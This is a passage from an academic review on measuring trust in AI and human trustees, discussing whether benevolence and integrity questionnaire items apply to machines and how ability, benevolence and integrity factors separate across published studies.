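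The second step is easier to defend for benevolence than for integrity. Mayer and colleagues define integrity as holding to principles that the trustor accepts, and some machines do something like this. Prahl (2025), in *Mortal vs. Machine*, a proposal for measuring trust in people and robots with one scale, points out that robots have "operational values" in the form of cost functions or learned reward weights, which determine trade-offs such as speed against safety. A delivery robot that always gives way to pedestrians follows a principle that most pedestrians accept. Whether it adheres to the principle depends on whether adhering requires some grasp of the reasons for it, and the questionnaire's wording doesn't settle that.

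### A false belief is still a belief

Even if the first two steps were correct, the third would not follow. Perceived trustworthiness consists of the trustor's beliefs, and a scale can accurately measure a false belief. A swindler's victims may give him the highest score for benevolence even though he has no goodwill toward them. The scale has still worked, because it was meant to record what they thought of him.

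Everett and colleagues defend AI scales this way. They divide trust in AI into performance trust, which concerns whether the system is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. On their account, moral trust requires only that people treat the AI as a moral agent, whether or not it is one. The two kinds of trust can differ for the same system, which may be highly capable but deceptive, or ethically sound but unreliable. The review cites meta-analytic work in which both performance and perceptions of benevolent rule-following influenced trust. It also gives the example of autonomous weapons, which could be more efficient than soldiers but which people strongly distrust, largely because they consider the weapons less moral.

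That last example supports integrity items more than benevolence items, because someone who lives far from any battlefield can object to autonomous weapons without worrying about their own welfare. The review broadly groups integrity and benevolence under the ethical side of moral trust, so evidence that "morality" affects trust in AI doesn't show that people have a separate belief about the AI's goodwill toward them.

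People can speak of trusting something without thinking that it cares about them. Drivers say that they trust their brakes, but few would agree that the brakes are concerned about their welfare. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett as evidence that people really do take AI to be something they can trust. Its participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. This result is weak evidence that scale items about benevolence and integrity make sense for an AI.

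The swindler also differs from an AI in a way that helps the critics, because he could have cared about his victims and they know what that would have been like. Respondents who think an AI is not the kind of thing that could care have no level of perceived benevolence to report, not even a low one. The critics' argument can therefore still hold if its second step says that respondents think the question doesn't apply, instead of making a claim about AI itself. Researchers can find out how many respondents think this, and the answer may differ between a floor-cleaning robot and a chat assistant.

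### Four meanings of "the AI cares about my interests"

People who do accept the question may still mean different things by agreeing with it.

| Reading | What the respondent believes | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal belief | The AI has a real concern for them | Evidence about whether it has a mind |
| Figure of speech | The AI behaves as a caring person would | How it treats them |
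| Judgement of the makers | The people behind the AI mean well | News about the company, with the AI unchanged |
| Judgement of usefulness | The AI gets them what they want | How well it performs |

Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, provides terms for parts of this table. A realist about robot minds believes the robot really has the mental state. For a fictionalist, the state exists within a story, as Hamlet's doubts do. A reductionist thinks something non-mental makes the sentence true. This covers the fourth reading, where "cares about my interests" is true because the system performs well. Datteri also describes agnostics, who have no belief on the matter. They may well choose the midpoint on a trust scale. The scheme does not cover the third reading because that reading is about someone other than the robot.

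Datteri's categories are conceptual, and he reports no data on how common each is. He argues against the assumption that people can attribute mental states to robots without committing themselves to anything, and he holds that different commitments amount to different sets of beliefs about the robot. If he is right, two respondents who both mark 5, one as a realist and one as a fictionalist, believe different things about the robot.

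Respondents can interpret benevolence items about an AI in several ways, and some are more of a problem than others. A researcher might accept literal and figurative answers together, as long as both depend on how the AI treats the respondent. Answers about the AI's makers are more damaging because they describe a different trustee. Answers about the AI's usefulness turn the benevolence subscale into a mislabeled second ability subscale.

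Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested literal against figurative readings of statements about knowledge, but not about care. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". Some participants read that Jarvis knew about the pollution and others that he did not. They then rated four statements, shown on one screen: that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, that he "knew" it (in inverted commas), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it.

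If people credit robots with knowledge only as a manner of speaking, they should prefer to put "knew" in inverted commas or say "had information" when those options are available, but Stuart and Kneer's participants did not. The wording had a small effect overall, but this effect did not differ significantly between the robot, the human and the company (p = .390, with a negligible effect size of .004).

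This is evidence against the idea that people talk loosely about machines and would switch to more careful wording if offered it. It is weaker evidence about trust scales, for three reasons. The story stated that Jarvis knew, so participants could agree just by accepting the story. The four statements were also compatible, and participants did not have to choose between them. Finally, caring about someone requires a motive, whereas knowing that a fertiliser pollutes requires only information. A comparable test for benevolence would leave the AI's motives out of the description and ask respondents which of three statements comes closest to what they mean: "cares about my interests", "acts as if it cares about my interests" or "is useful to me".

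Participants in the experiment blamed the company about as much as they blamed the human, and credited it with about as much knowledge. Mayer and Davis's original trustee, "top management", was also a group. Some of their respondents may have been thinking of particular managers, but others may have meant, somewhat figuratively, that the firm's policies were good for workers. So the human version of the scale can't simply serve as the literal standard from which the AI version departs.

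To test whether people are rating an assistant's makers when asked about its benevolence, a researcher could give everyone the same conversation with the assistant and tell half of them that the company behind it treats its own staff badly. This reflects badly on the company's character but gives little evidence about how the assistant treats users. If the assistant's benevolence score falls, respondents were at least partly rating the company. Measuring opinions of the developers separately would also help. One of the automation questionnaires in Everett and colleagues' review has a subscale for this, with the item "The developers are trustworthy".

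If the usefulness reading is right, benevolence scores should follow performance. A researcher could test this by having the assistant fail at a task unrelated to motives, such as long division, and checking whether its benevolence score drops along with its ability score. But people also think less of a colleague's character when the colleague does poor work, so the experiment needs a comparison condition with a human trustee. A clearly larger drop in benevolence for the AI would support the usefulness reading.

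PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a recent experiment that is indirectly relevant to these readings. In it, 447 participants judged warm and competent chatbots that gave advice in moral situations. When the stakes were low, they tended to consider the warm chatbot more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotions, and took its warmth as a sign of good intentions. When the stakes were high, they ascribed more moral agency and emotional capacity to the competent one, particularly if it recommended weighing the consequences.

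The low-stakes result is hard to explain on a pure usefulness reading, since tone alone made people more inclined to see good intentions. But it fits the literal and figurative readings equally well. The high-stakes result suggests that competence itself can lead people to see a chatbot as more moral, so ability and benevolence may be hard to separate.

### How often people reject the question

The simplest way to find out whether people think an item applies to a machine is to let them mark it as not applicable. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, did this with several trust questionnaires for robots. In their first study, participants read about a non-humanoid robot helping in a fire evacuation. They could rate each item or mark it as not applicable, either to this robot or to robots in general. A second study used a humanoid robot that played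 a game.

The items that people rejected included moral adjectives from the Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire by Malle and Ullman in which respondents judge how well words such as "reliable" or "authentic" fit a robot. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), Malle and Ullman cut the questionnaire from 62 items to 32 and then to 16. In the first study, almost half the participants rejected a few of the adjectives, and the average rejection rate across the whole subscale was 34.3 per cent. The averages in the second study were 19.4 and 4.0 per cent.

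Prahl describes these results differently, writing that across two experiments "nearly half of all benevolence-type survey items" were flagged as not applicable to robots. The "almost half" was a share of participants, not of items, and it applied to a few adjectives in one of the two studies. His example, "This robot is principled", is also not a benevolence item. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, it belongs to integrity, which Prahl keeps in a revised form. The error matters because he uses the figure as a main reason for dropping benevolence. An average of 34.3 per cent is still high enough to worry anyone who uses these items for a rescue robot, but 4.0 per cent would not trouble most researchers.

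Chita-Tegmark and colleagues also found that the rejection rate changed with the scenario even for items that people had marked as inapplicable to robots *in general*. If respondents believed that "kind" could not apply to any robot, a game and a human shape should have made no difference. Many seem to have judged the robot in front of them, or whichever robots it brought to mind, rather than robots as a category. This is evidence against the philosophers' claim as a description of what ordinary respondents think, but the philosophers could still be right about robots.

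Most trust questionnaires give no way to reject an item, and the effect on the scores can be large. Suppose that a third of respondents think a benevolence item doesn't apply to an AI, and that the other two thirds rate it 5 on average. If people can opt out, the mean is 5. If they can't, and the reluctant third choose the midpoint, it is

$$\frac{2 \times 5 + 4}{3} \approx 4.67$$

If they strongly disagree instead, the mean is about 3.67. The same opinions produce three different means, so a human adviser with an average of 5 would tie with the AI, beat it narrowly or beat it by a wide margin, depending on which mean is used. The first mean leaves out a third of the sample, and that third probably differs from the rest in its general view of machines, so the first mean can't simply be treated as the correct one.

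Overall trust scores held steady in Chita-Tegmark and colleagues' studies despite the rejected items. This offers limited reassurance, because the total for a respondent who skips the moral items comes mostly from performance items and can match that of someone who rated the robot on everything. The researchers recommend keeping such items but offering a "not applicable" option.

These rates come from short 2021 scenarios about two robots and shouldn't be applied to conversational AI. A chat assistant apologises, asks how the user is feeling and explains its reasons, which gives people far more to judge its character by than an evacuation robot does. Everett and colleagues argue that sincerity in particular matters more now, since systems such as ChatGPT have a reputation for "lying" when they produce falsehoods. The chatbot experiment that PsyPost describes suggests that people readily see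 intentions in a warm reply. This evidence makes widespread rejection less likely for chat assistants. But ratings collected without an opt-out can't confirm it, because they don't distinguish people who had a judgement to report from people who answered only because the form required a number.

### Prahl's two-factor scale

Prahl's remedy is to ask only what a person can answer about a human and a robot alike. His scale has ten items, five for ability and five for what he calls value congruence. Respondents rate each from 1 to 7. In shortened form they are:

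| Ability | Value congruence |
|---|---|
| Is very capable at the job | Applies consistent rules |
| Has abilities I feel confident about | Will follow agreed procedures, so I never have to worry |
| Knows enough about the work | Is fair in dealing with others |
| Has a reputation for succeeding | Makes decisions that reflect priorities like mine |
| Is reliable | Makes trade-offs that match my priorities |

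Prahl adapted eight of the ten items from the interpersonal scale, four from ability and four from integrity. Value congruence means that the trustee weighs evidence, constraints and objectives in a way that fits the trustor's own values. It has three components: how much weight the trustee gives each criterion, which constraints it treats as absolute, and how readily it trades one thing for another. In one of Prahl's examples, a robot dispensed drugs on a children's ward. It got the doses right, but it planned its routes for speed without regard to noise and kept waking the children, so the nurses overrode it. We can understand the nurses' objection without deciding whether the robot was honest.

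Prahl leaves benevolence out of the core scale because, in his view, robots cannot have real goodwill, and people who see kindness in a robot are making an inference about the designers and organisations behind it. He doesn't deny that a polite or empathic robot seems warmer and gets more compliance, but he attributes those effects to the people behind the machine as well. He presents this as the general explanation but does not test it. Researchers who need a measure of warmth or moral agency may add one to the core scale.

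The proposal is conceptual, and Prahl reports creating and analysing no new data. Prahl also acknowledges that the items have not been fully validated for both trustees. There is therefore no evidence yet that the ten items form two factors, or that their loadings and intercepts are equal for humans and robots, so it is premature for Prahl to call the scale "field-ready". In 2024 Esterwood and colleagues complained that nobody had robustly compared how trustworthiness measures perform across different agents. Prahl's scale is a candidate for such a comparison, which Prahl did not carry out.

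The items also fit Prahl's definition unevenly. Only the last two in the right-hand column are about whether the trustee's priorities match the respondent's. A robot could apply consistent rules and follow every agreed procedure while serving priorities that the respondent detests. Mayer and colleagues raised this problem when they said consistency was not enough for integrity. Respondents may answer the items about rules and procedures much as they answer the ability item about being reliable. The fairness item fits even less well, because Prahl says that value congruence differs from fairness. And although he set out to avoid mental-state verbs, one ability item is about the trustee's knowledge. Stuart and Kneer's results suggest that this will bother few people, but if so, it's less clear why words about the mind should disqualify an item in general.

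### The case for keeping benevolence

Value congruence cannot substitute for benevolence, because a person can perceive either one without the other. Prahl gives the example of a student who feels loved by her parents but thinks their values don't suit the career she wants. The reverse could happen with a hospital AI that allocates scarce treatment to save the most lives. A patient may agree completely with that principle and still know that the system will put them last. They would rate the system high on shared priorities and low on concern for their own welfare, but Prahl's scale doesn't measure the second judgement.

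There are practical reasons to ask whose interests an AI system serves. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that people can be right to distrust a system when its social context gives them good reason to think someone is using it against their interests. Such a system might still be accurate, reliable and faithful to its procedures. The value-congruence items could partly detect this problem if the person noticed that the system's trade-offs favoured somebody else, but a question about whose interests it serves is more direct. The item need not mention caring and could read "This system is used in a way that serves my interests", though a researcher who uses it has to acknowledge that the trustee now includes whoever runs the system.

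People also seem to distinguish kindness from principle as ideas. Bertram Malle's slides for the Origen Workshop (2025) describe a study in which participants sorted 41 words and phrases related to trust into as many groups as they liked. About three quarters made four or more groups. Words such as "caring", "kind" and "looks out for others" clustered together, apart from "moral", "fair" and "has integrity". People who separate "kind" from "fair" when sorting words may be unable to tell them apart in a chatbot, but the study is still a reason not to assume that a revised integrity subscale already covers goodwill.

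The importance of moral judgements also varies with the system. The Oxford-hosted review describes a preprint by Claessens and Everett in which performance and moral ratings were both associated with overall trust across 20 AI systems. Performance was the stronger indicator for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A scale that suits a warehouse robot, the kind of machine Prahl mostly has in mind, may therefore leave out much of what matters about other systems.

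The critics' premise gives another reason to keep the benevolence subscale. If AI systems have no goodwill, then people who believe that a chatbot cares about them are mistaken, and researchers have to ask about that belief to learn how common the mistake is. Dropping the subscale would hide the respondents the philosophers worry about, who rate the AI as highly benevolent.

None of this justifies the usual practice of changing only the noun that names the trustee and reporting the mean. An item that a third of respondents reject for a robot and nobody rejects for a human is a bad item for comparing the two directly, and Prahl is right to leave it out of the comparison score. Researchers can still include it after the core scale, with a "not applicable" option for both trustees, and report how many people chose that option alongside the mean for everyone else. Placing an item about the makers'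 intentions next to it would help show whose goodwill the remaining respondents had in mind.

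## Whether ability, benevolence and integrity stay separate factors for AI trustees

Even if respondents accept benevolence and integrity items as sensible questions about an AI, they may not distinguish between the two, and the two scores would then measure one belief. Factor analysis can detect this. Published results for AI trustees are inconsistent. In some studies integrity items load on the same factor as benevolence items, in others they load with ability items, and in others they form a separate factor.

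Many of these studies start with exploratory factor analysis (EFA), which lets every item load on every factor. Unlike confirmatory factor analysis, it doesn't require researchers to specify a structure in advance. Researchers decide how many factors to keep, often using parallel analysis, which retains factors that explain more variance than factors extracted from random data. They then rotate the solution so that, as far as possible, each item loads on only one factor. An oblique rotation suits trust because it allows factors to correlate, and people who think a trustee is capable usually think it is decent too.

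### Integrity with benevolence

Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, surveyed 640 Americans, with quotas for gender, age and race. Respondents rated "smart technologies", which covered consumer AI products in general. The researchers wrote items for benevolence, integrity and competence, their word for ability. They drew on Mayer and colleagues and on a parallel model for technology by McKnight and colleagues, which replaces benevolence, integrity and ability with helpfulness, reliability and functionality.

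The three sets of items produced two factors, which the researchers named human-like trust and functionality trust. These are the loadings of nine of the eleven items, with the wording shortened:

| "Smart technologies …" | Written for | Human-like trust | Functionality trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| care about our well-being | Benevolence | .92 | −.08 |
| are sincerely concerned about users' problems | Benevolence | .89 | −.04 |
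| try to be helpful, not selfish | Benevolence | .81 | −.02 |
| are truthful in their dealings | Integrity | .79 | .09 |
| are honest and do not abuse their advantage | Integrity | .82 | .05 |
| keep commitments and promises | Integrity | .60 | .29 |
| work well | Competence | .04 | .81 |
| are reliable | Competence | −.06 | .92 |
| are dependable | Competence | .03 | .84 |

The items separate unusually cleanly into the two factors. Only the item about promises shows any tendency to load on the other factor, perhaps because a product that does what was promised is also one that works.

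The result depends partly on how the researchers sorted the items. They counted "reliable" and "dependable" as competence, although reliability corresponds to integrity in McKnight's model. If we count these items as integrity, the same loadings split integrity in two, with the honesty items loading with benevolence and the consistency items with competence. The researchers' choice is defensible because Mayer and colleagues would not call consistency alone integrity, but the claim that "integrity merges with benevolence" applies only to the honesty items.

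Choung and colleagues also report the analysis carelessly in places. The text describes a principal components analysis with oblimin rotation, but the note under the loadings table describes principal axis factoring with promax rotation. The table prints the same wording for the two remaining competence items, so the real text of one is missing. The loadings are clear enough that either method would probably give the same pattern. The paper does not report results for a three-factor solution.

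Even the two remaining factors, human-like trust and functionality trust, correlated at .75. If both scores had a reliability of about .9, the underlying beliefs would correlate at about .83. Both factors also predicted the intention to use smart technologies similarly, with total effects of .36 for human-like trust and .42 for functionality trust.

A more direct test came in 2026, when *The persuasive power of large language models* reused the eleven items. In this experiment, 403 Americans read a paragraph about a new chatbot from either an American or a Chinese company, and rated it before exchanging a word with it. The researchers then compared two structures with CFA:

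| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | .955 | .106 | .035 |
| Three factors | .957 | .107 | .034 |
| Two factors, one error covariance freed | .978 | .076 | .028 |

(SRMR is the standardised root mean square residual. As with the RMSEA, lower is better.)

The two-factor model is a restricted version of the three-factor one. It makes benevolence and integrity correlate perfectly and gives them the same correlation with competence. Three factors have three correlations among them and two factors have one, so the two-factor model saves two parameters and has 43 degrees of freedom instead of 41. Adding the third factor can therefore only lower chi-square, and researchers have to judge whether it lowers it enough to be worth the trouble. In this case the CFI improved by .002, while the RMSEA got slightly worse. That is possible because of how the RMSEA works:

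$$\mathrm{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N-1)}}$$

N is the sample size. The three-factor model had slightly less total misfit but fewer degrees of freedom to divide it by. Solving the formula for χ² gives about 237 for two factors and 230 for three. Because the published values are rounded, the true drop could be from about 4 to 11 points. A chi-square test needs a drop of 6 here to favour the third factor, so it might or might not have done so.

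The factor correlation of .966 between benevolence and integrity mattered more. It means that the two factors shared 93 per cent of their variance, whereas the benevolence factor explained only 66 per cent of the variance in its own items. If we knew a respondent's score on the benevolence factor exactly, we could predict their score on the integrity factor with a typical error of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two scores are in practice one score, so it was reasonable for the researchers to drop the third factor regardless of the chi-square result.

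However, neither model fitted well. Their RMSEAs were .106 and .107, above both the limit of .10 that Choung and colleagues accept and the common limit of .08. About half of the misfit came from two benevolence items, one about caring for our well-being and the other about being sincerely concerned about users' problems. Answers to these two items correlated more strongly than a shared factor could explain. The researchers attributed this to overlapping wording and let the two items' errors correlate, which lowered the RMSEA to .076.

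Both items are about caring, while the third benevolence item is about being helpful and unselfish. Another explanation is therefore that respondents may have held a belief about whether the chatbot cares that was separate from their view of its general decency. If they did, the analysis merged integrity with the weaker part of benevolence and treated the rest as error. A factor with only two items is hard to distinguish from an effect of similar wording, but a few more items about caring, each worded differently, would show which it is.

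The experiment gives firmer evidence that ability is separate from benevolence and integrity. Participants rated the chatbot described as Chinese about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on human-like trust than the one described as American, but rated the two almost the same on functionality trust (p = .976). The descriptions differed only in the chatbot's name and country. The lower human-like ratings also suggest that some participants were thinking of the chatbot's makers when they answered those items. Because the researchers had already merged benevolence and integrity, the experiment does not show whether the country affected one more than the other.

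These two studies agree, but they used the same six items about character, so their agreement could come from those items rather than from how people think about AI.

### A factor named "benevolence and integrity"

Sun and colleagues seem to provide independent support. They collected 72 items, most of them from earlier scales for people and machines, and cut them to 22. Parallel analysis of their first sample supported four or five factors, and they kept four: competence trust, affective trust, perceived risk, and "benevolence and integrity". This structure fitted well in a second sample of 1,426 people in China and the United States (CFI = .956, RMSEA = .055).

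The last factor's items cover less than its name suggests. Two of the five are about confiding in the AI or talking freely to it, two are about the AI not criticising the respondent in front of others and not thinking their worries silly, and one is about it not knowingly hurting the respondent's organisation. None is about whether the AI is fair, keeps its word or has principles. "My needs and desires are very important to AI", a standard benevolence item with the trustee changed to AI, loaded on affective trust, along with "AI is my close friend". "The AI is deceptive", the item closest to measuring honesty, loaded on perceived risk.

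The usual contents of benevolence and integrity ended up on different factors, and the factor named after them is mostly about having a discreet and uncritical listener. Sun and colleagues report no model that splits this factor in two, and such a model would have had hardly any integrity items to put on the second factor. The good fit shows that four factors describe these 22 items well, but it doesn't show whether people distinguish an AI's goodwill from its principles.

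The perceived-risk factor should also be interpreted with some caution, because all five of its items are negative statements. Negative items often cluster simply because some respondents read them less carefully or dislike disagreeing. If the honesty item had been worded positively, as "The AI is honest", it might have loaded on a different factor.

### Integrity with ability

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, found integrity on the other side. They used a semantic differential, in which respondents rate the trustee between two opposite adjectives, such as "dishonest" and "honest". The 33 pairs covered cognitive and affective trust, a distinction McAllister made for colleagues at work. Each of the 151 participants rated the agents in two short scenarios, each of which put an agent in one of four roles, such as a study tutor or a self-driving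 taxi.

The agent was an AI in some scenarios and a human in others, which makes this one of the few scale-development studies to include a human trustee. Each participant apparently rated one of each. The results table gives loadings for all responses together and for the AI responses alone. Each cell below shows the loading on the cognitive factor, then the affective factor.

| Adjective | All responses | AI only |
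|---|---|---|
| Reliable | .91 / .00 | .92 / −.06 |
| Competent | .90 / .02 | .92 / −.02 |
| Experienced | .75 / .09 | .61 / .16 |
| Honest | .69 / .18 | .74 / .10 |
| Fair | .66 / .27 | .66 / .27 |
| Altruistic | .22 / .63 | .21 / .62 |
| Caring | .05 / .88 | −.06 / .94 |
| Empathetic | −.11 / .99 | −.16 / .97 |

"Honest" and "fair" loaded with "competent" on the cognitive factor, while "caring" and "empathetic" formed a separate factor. The loadings for all responses, human and AI together, hardly differ from those for the AI responses alone. This suggests that the grouping does not arise because "honest" comes to mean "accurate" when the trustee is a machine, though the grouping would fit such a shift in meaning. If the shift were the explanation, the human responses should have pulled "honest" away from the cognitive factor and made the two sets of loadings clearly different.

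The comparison is weaker than it appears, because the AI responses make up about half of the full set, so the two columns are bound to resemble each other. Shang and colleagues don't report separate loadings for the human agents, but we can make a rough estimate by treating each loading for all responses as the average of a human and an AI loading. "Honest" would then load at about .64 on the cognitive factor for a human and .74 for an AI. The difference is in the expected direction, but with about 150 responses per agent it could easily be chance. The largest estimated gap is for "experienced", at about .89 for a human and .61 for an AI. This makes sense, since experience is a sign of competence in a doctor, but it is doubtful whether the idea applies to software. This gap concerns ability, which was supposed to transfer to AI without trouble.

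The scenarios may also have produced the two factors. They varied the agent's trustworthiness by either a cognitive or an affective route, but did not vary its honesty separately. If an agent's skill varies between scenarios and the text doesn't describe its honesty, people will probably infer its honesty from what the text does describe. Only three of the initial 33 pairs were about integrity, and one of those, "sincere", was dropped.

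Shang and colleagues dropped adjectives that did not load clearly on one factor, including "benevolent", "well-intentioned" and "supportive". These were the words closest to benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' sense of wanting to do the trustor good. The adjectives left on the affective factor mostly describe warmth, such as "empathetic", "sensitive", "patient" and "cordial". Someone can have all of these qualities and still intend to cheat the trustor.

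Shang and colleagues present a confirmatory analysis with their second study, but it seems to have reused the original data. The second study had 88 responses and used the final 27 items. The analysis has 494 degrees of freedom, which matches a two-factor model with 33 items, and its chi-square and RMSEA imply about 300 responses. If it did reuse the original data, it cannot confirm the factor structure, because the structure was derived from those data.

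In a study with ordinary agreement items, integrity again did not form its own factor, and neither did benevolence. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, began with 14 items covering competence, benevolence, integrity, social-emotional responsiveness and transparency, without assuming that each would be a factor. An exploratory factor analysis with 455 people led to a ten-item scale with three factors: instrumental trust, relational trust and trust grounded in transparency.

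When the trustee is a chatbot, honesty could plausibly group with ability, because telling the truth is part of how well a text-producing system works. A chatbot that invents a court case both fails at its task and misleads its user, so a respondent who has seen this happen has little reason to separate the two. People have a reason to separate them when judging an employee, who can be bad at a job but honest about it. Choung and colleagues asked about smart technologies in general in 2021, before text-generating assistants were in wide use. Their longest honesty item is about not abusing information and advantage, which concerns motive, and this may be why honesty grouped with benevolence in their study.

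### Results that keep three factors

The clearest case for three factors is *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, with 270 participants. Its CFA had six factors: ability, benevolence, integrity, and three for how multifunctional, intelligent and human-like the assistant seemed. The fit was good, with a CFI of .968 and an RMSEA of .056. A six-factor model can fit well overall even if two of its factors are nearly identical, so the relations between the factors matter more. The researchers report them as the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT):

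$$\mathrm{HTMT} = \frac{\bar{r}_{12}}{\sqrt{\bar{r}_{11}\,\bar{r}_{22}}}$$

The ratio divides the average correlation between items from different subscales by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each subscale. If items correlate as strongly across subscales as within them, the ratio is 1 and there is no reason to think the subscales measure different things. A common upper limit for calling them distinct is .90.

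The highest ratio among all 15 pairs was .676, for ability and integrity, so the ratio for benevolence and integrity was no higher than that. In the persuasion experiment, the factor correlation between benevolence and integrity was .966. The two statistics estimate roughly the same thing, and with samples of 270 and 403, sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap. Participants in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* saw an assistant at work on a platform rather than just a paragraph about a company's new product, and the study's items differ from Choung's. Either difference might explain the result. People can therefore separate an AI's goodwill from its honesty under some conditions. Integrity was closest to ability in this study, much as honesty went with competence in Shang's.

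A later experiment by Shang and colleagues also points to three factors. Participants read dialogues with an AI assistant and rated it on the 27 adjectives and on the moral adjectives of the Multidimensional Measure of Trust. An EFA of 168 responses gave the cognitive and affective factors and a third made up mainly of moral words such as "ethical", "principled", "has integrity" and "candid". Integrity had not formed a separate factor when only two or three adjectives measured it, but it did when the researchers added more. The separation was imperfect, since several cognitive adjectives, including "consistent" and "careful", overlapped with other factors. Still, the result suggests that some of the merging in other studies comes from having too few integrity items to form a factor. Choung had three, and Sun had almost none.

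The third study that appears to keep the factors separate is weaker evidence. In *The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave a ten-item scale to 836 pupils at a middle school in southwest China. Four items were about competence, three about benevolence and three about integrity ("My AI is truthful in its dealings with me"). The three-factor model fitted very well (CFI = .99, RMSEA = .05).

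Wang and colleagues report neither a two-factor model for comparison nor the correlations among the factors. Without either, the fit is almost no evidence of whether the pupils distinguished benevolence from integrity, because splitting a factor in two can never increase chi-square. In the persuasion experiment, the three-factor model had a CFI only .002 higher than the two-factor one. If the difference were as small for the pupils, a two-factor model would also have a CFI of about .99. Wang and colleagues then combined all ten items into a single trust score with an alpha of .93, which implies an average correlation of about .57 between items. Either three moderately distinct factors or one broad factor could produce that average.

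Items originally written for machines can also produce three factors, as in the System Trustworthiness Scale, but those factors may not correspond to ability, benevolence and integrity.

### The same overlap with human trustees

These studies don't show that merging is peculiar to AI, because we shouldn't expect benevolence and integrity to be fully distinct for people either. The division is fairly recent. In the 1970s, management researcher John Gabarro interviewed newly appointed managers over three years about why they trusted their subordinates. Two of the bases he identified were competence and character, and character included honesty, fairness, openness, caring motives and predictability. Mayer and colleagues later divided character into benevolence and integrity. The two factors that Choung found for smart technologies closely resemble Gabarro's competence and character, so the AI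 result could fit an older description of trust between people.

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, a 2007 meta-analysis of 132 samples of people rating leaders or co-workers, Colquitt, Scott and LePine also treated it as an open question whether benevolence and integrity have separate effects on trust. They cited two studies that had failed to find significant, unique effects for both. They still expected separate effects, because fairness and moral character make a person predictable over the long run, which is a rational ground for trust, whereas being cared for creates an emotional attachment.

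They group integrity with ability as a cognitive source of trust and treat benevolence as a separate, emotional one. Shang found the same pattern with AI and human agents combined. Theorists of trust between people had therefore already predicted both ways in which integrity stops being a separate factor for AI. It merges either with benevolence as part of character or with ability as part of a rational assessment.

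The absence of unique effects is weaker evidence of merging than a factor correlation near 1. When two predictors correlate at r, the sampling variance of each one's estimated effect grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

When two predictors correlate at .75, the variance inflation factor is about 2.3, so researchers need more than twice the sample to separate their effects as precisely as if the predictors were unrelated. Studies of managers and colleagues may therefore have missed real separate effects because their samples were somewhat too small. For an AI scale with a correlation of .966, the factor is about 15, and hardly any realistic survey would be large enough to separate the effects.

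The .966 correlation therefore needs to be compared with the correlations for human trustees. Mayer and Davis's subscales correlate at .73 to .78, which looks much lower. But if those are correlations between scale scores, they need correcting for measurement error, and with reliabilities of about .85 they would rise to between .86 and .92, still below .966 but much closer to it. Mayer and Davis also tested their separate factors only against a single general factor, not against a model that merges just benevolence and integrity, the merger Choung's results suggest.

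Familiarity could explain the remaining difference. Mayer and Davis's respondents worked for the managers they rated and had probably seen them be kind and unprincipled, or strict and fair, on different occasions. The participants in the persuasion experiment had read only one paragraph. A comparison with a human stranger would be fairer, and *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* (Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade, 2025) comes close to providing one.

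In one experiment, 204 employees in Switzerland watched a short video of a job interview. The interviewer confronted the candidate, Anna, about having sent sensitive information to a whole department in her last job. She either apologised or blamed unclear instructions. Participants then rated her on one item each for ability, benevolence, integrity, general trust and willingness to take a risk with her. In an exploratory factor analysis, the first four items formed a single factor, separate from the risk item. One item per belief was too few for ability, benevolence and integrity to form separate factors, but people who thought Anna honest evidently tended to think her capable and well-meaning too.

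Later the participants read a chat about Anna's work for a local volleyball club and answered a longer questionnaire, with four items for ability, five for benevolence and four for integrity. Maliqi and colleagues specified three factors in advance and placed them under one higher-order factor for trustworthiness. The fit was mediocre, with a CFI of .912 and an RMSEA of .084. They then removed four items that loaded weakly: one for ability, two for benevolence and one from a separate measure of cognitive trust. The CFI rose to .938, but the RMSEA barely changed, at .085.

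The result for a human trustee was no tidier than the results for AI ones. Maliqi and colleagues had to discard two of the five benevolence items to make the structure work, even though benevolence clearly applies to people. If this had happened with a chatbot, many readers would have taken it as proof that benevolence does not apply to machines. The study reports neither a competing two-factor model nor the correlation between benevolence and integrity, so it provides no human figure to compare with .966.

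The trustworthiness score for Anna had an alpha of .93. If this score covers the ten items left after pruning, the average correlation between them was about .57, the same as for the ten items about AI that Wang and colleagues gave to pupils. The comparison is rough, because adults judging a stranger on a seven-point scale and teenagers judging AI on a four-point scale differ in too many ways for the match to mean much. But it is not evidence that people's beliefs about an AI correlate more strongly with each other than their beliefs about a person they have just met.

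On this evidence, most of the merging is not specific to AI. Benevolence and integrity also overlap heavily for human trustees, and the overlap probably grows when people know little about the trustee. The .966 is the strongest candidate for an AI effect, but it comes from a single sample of people who had never used the product they rated, on a scale with three items for each belief. The tendency of honesty to join ability is more plausibly specific to machines, because accuracy and truthfulness are hard to separate in a system that answers questions. Yet the clearest case is Shang's scale, where honesty seems to have joined ability for the human agents as well.

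## Studies that put the same items to human and AI trustees

A survey about chatbots and a survey about job candidates differ in their trustees, their items, their respondents and how much those respondents know. Researchers can remove most of these differences by asking about human and machine trustees in the same words. Some have done this, but they have usually compared average scores without first testing whether the items measure the same construct for both trustees.

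### The vocabulary of trust

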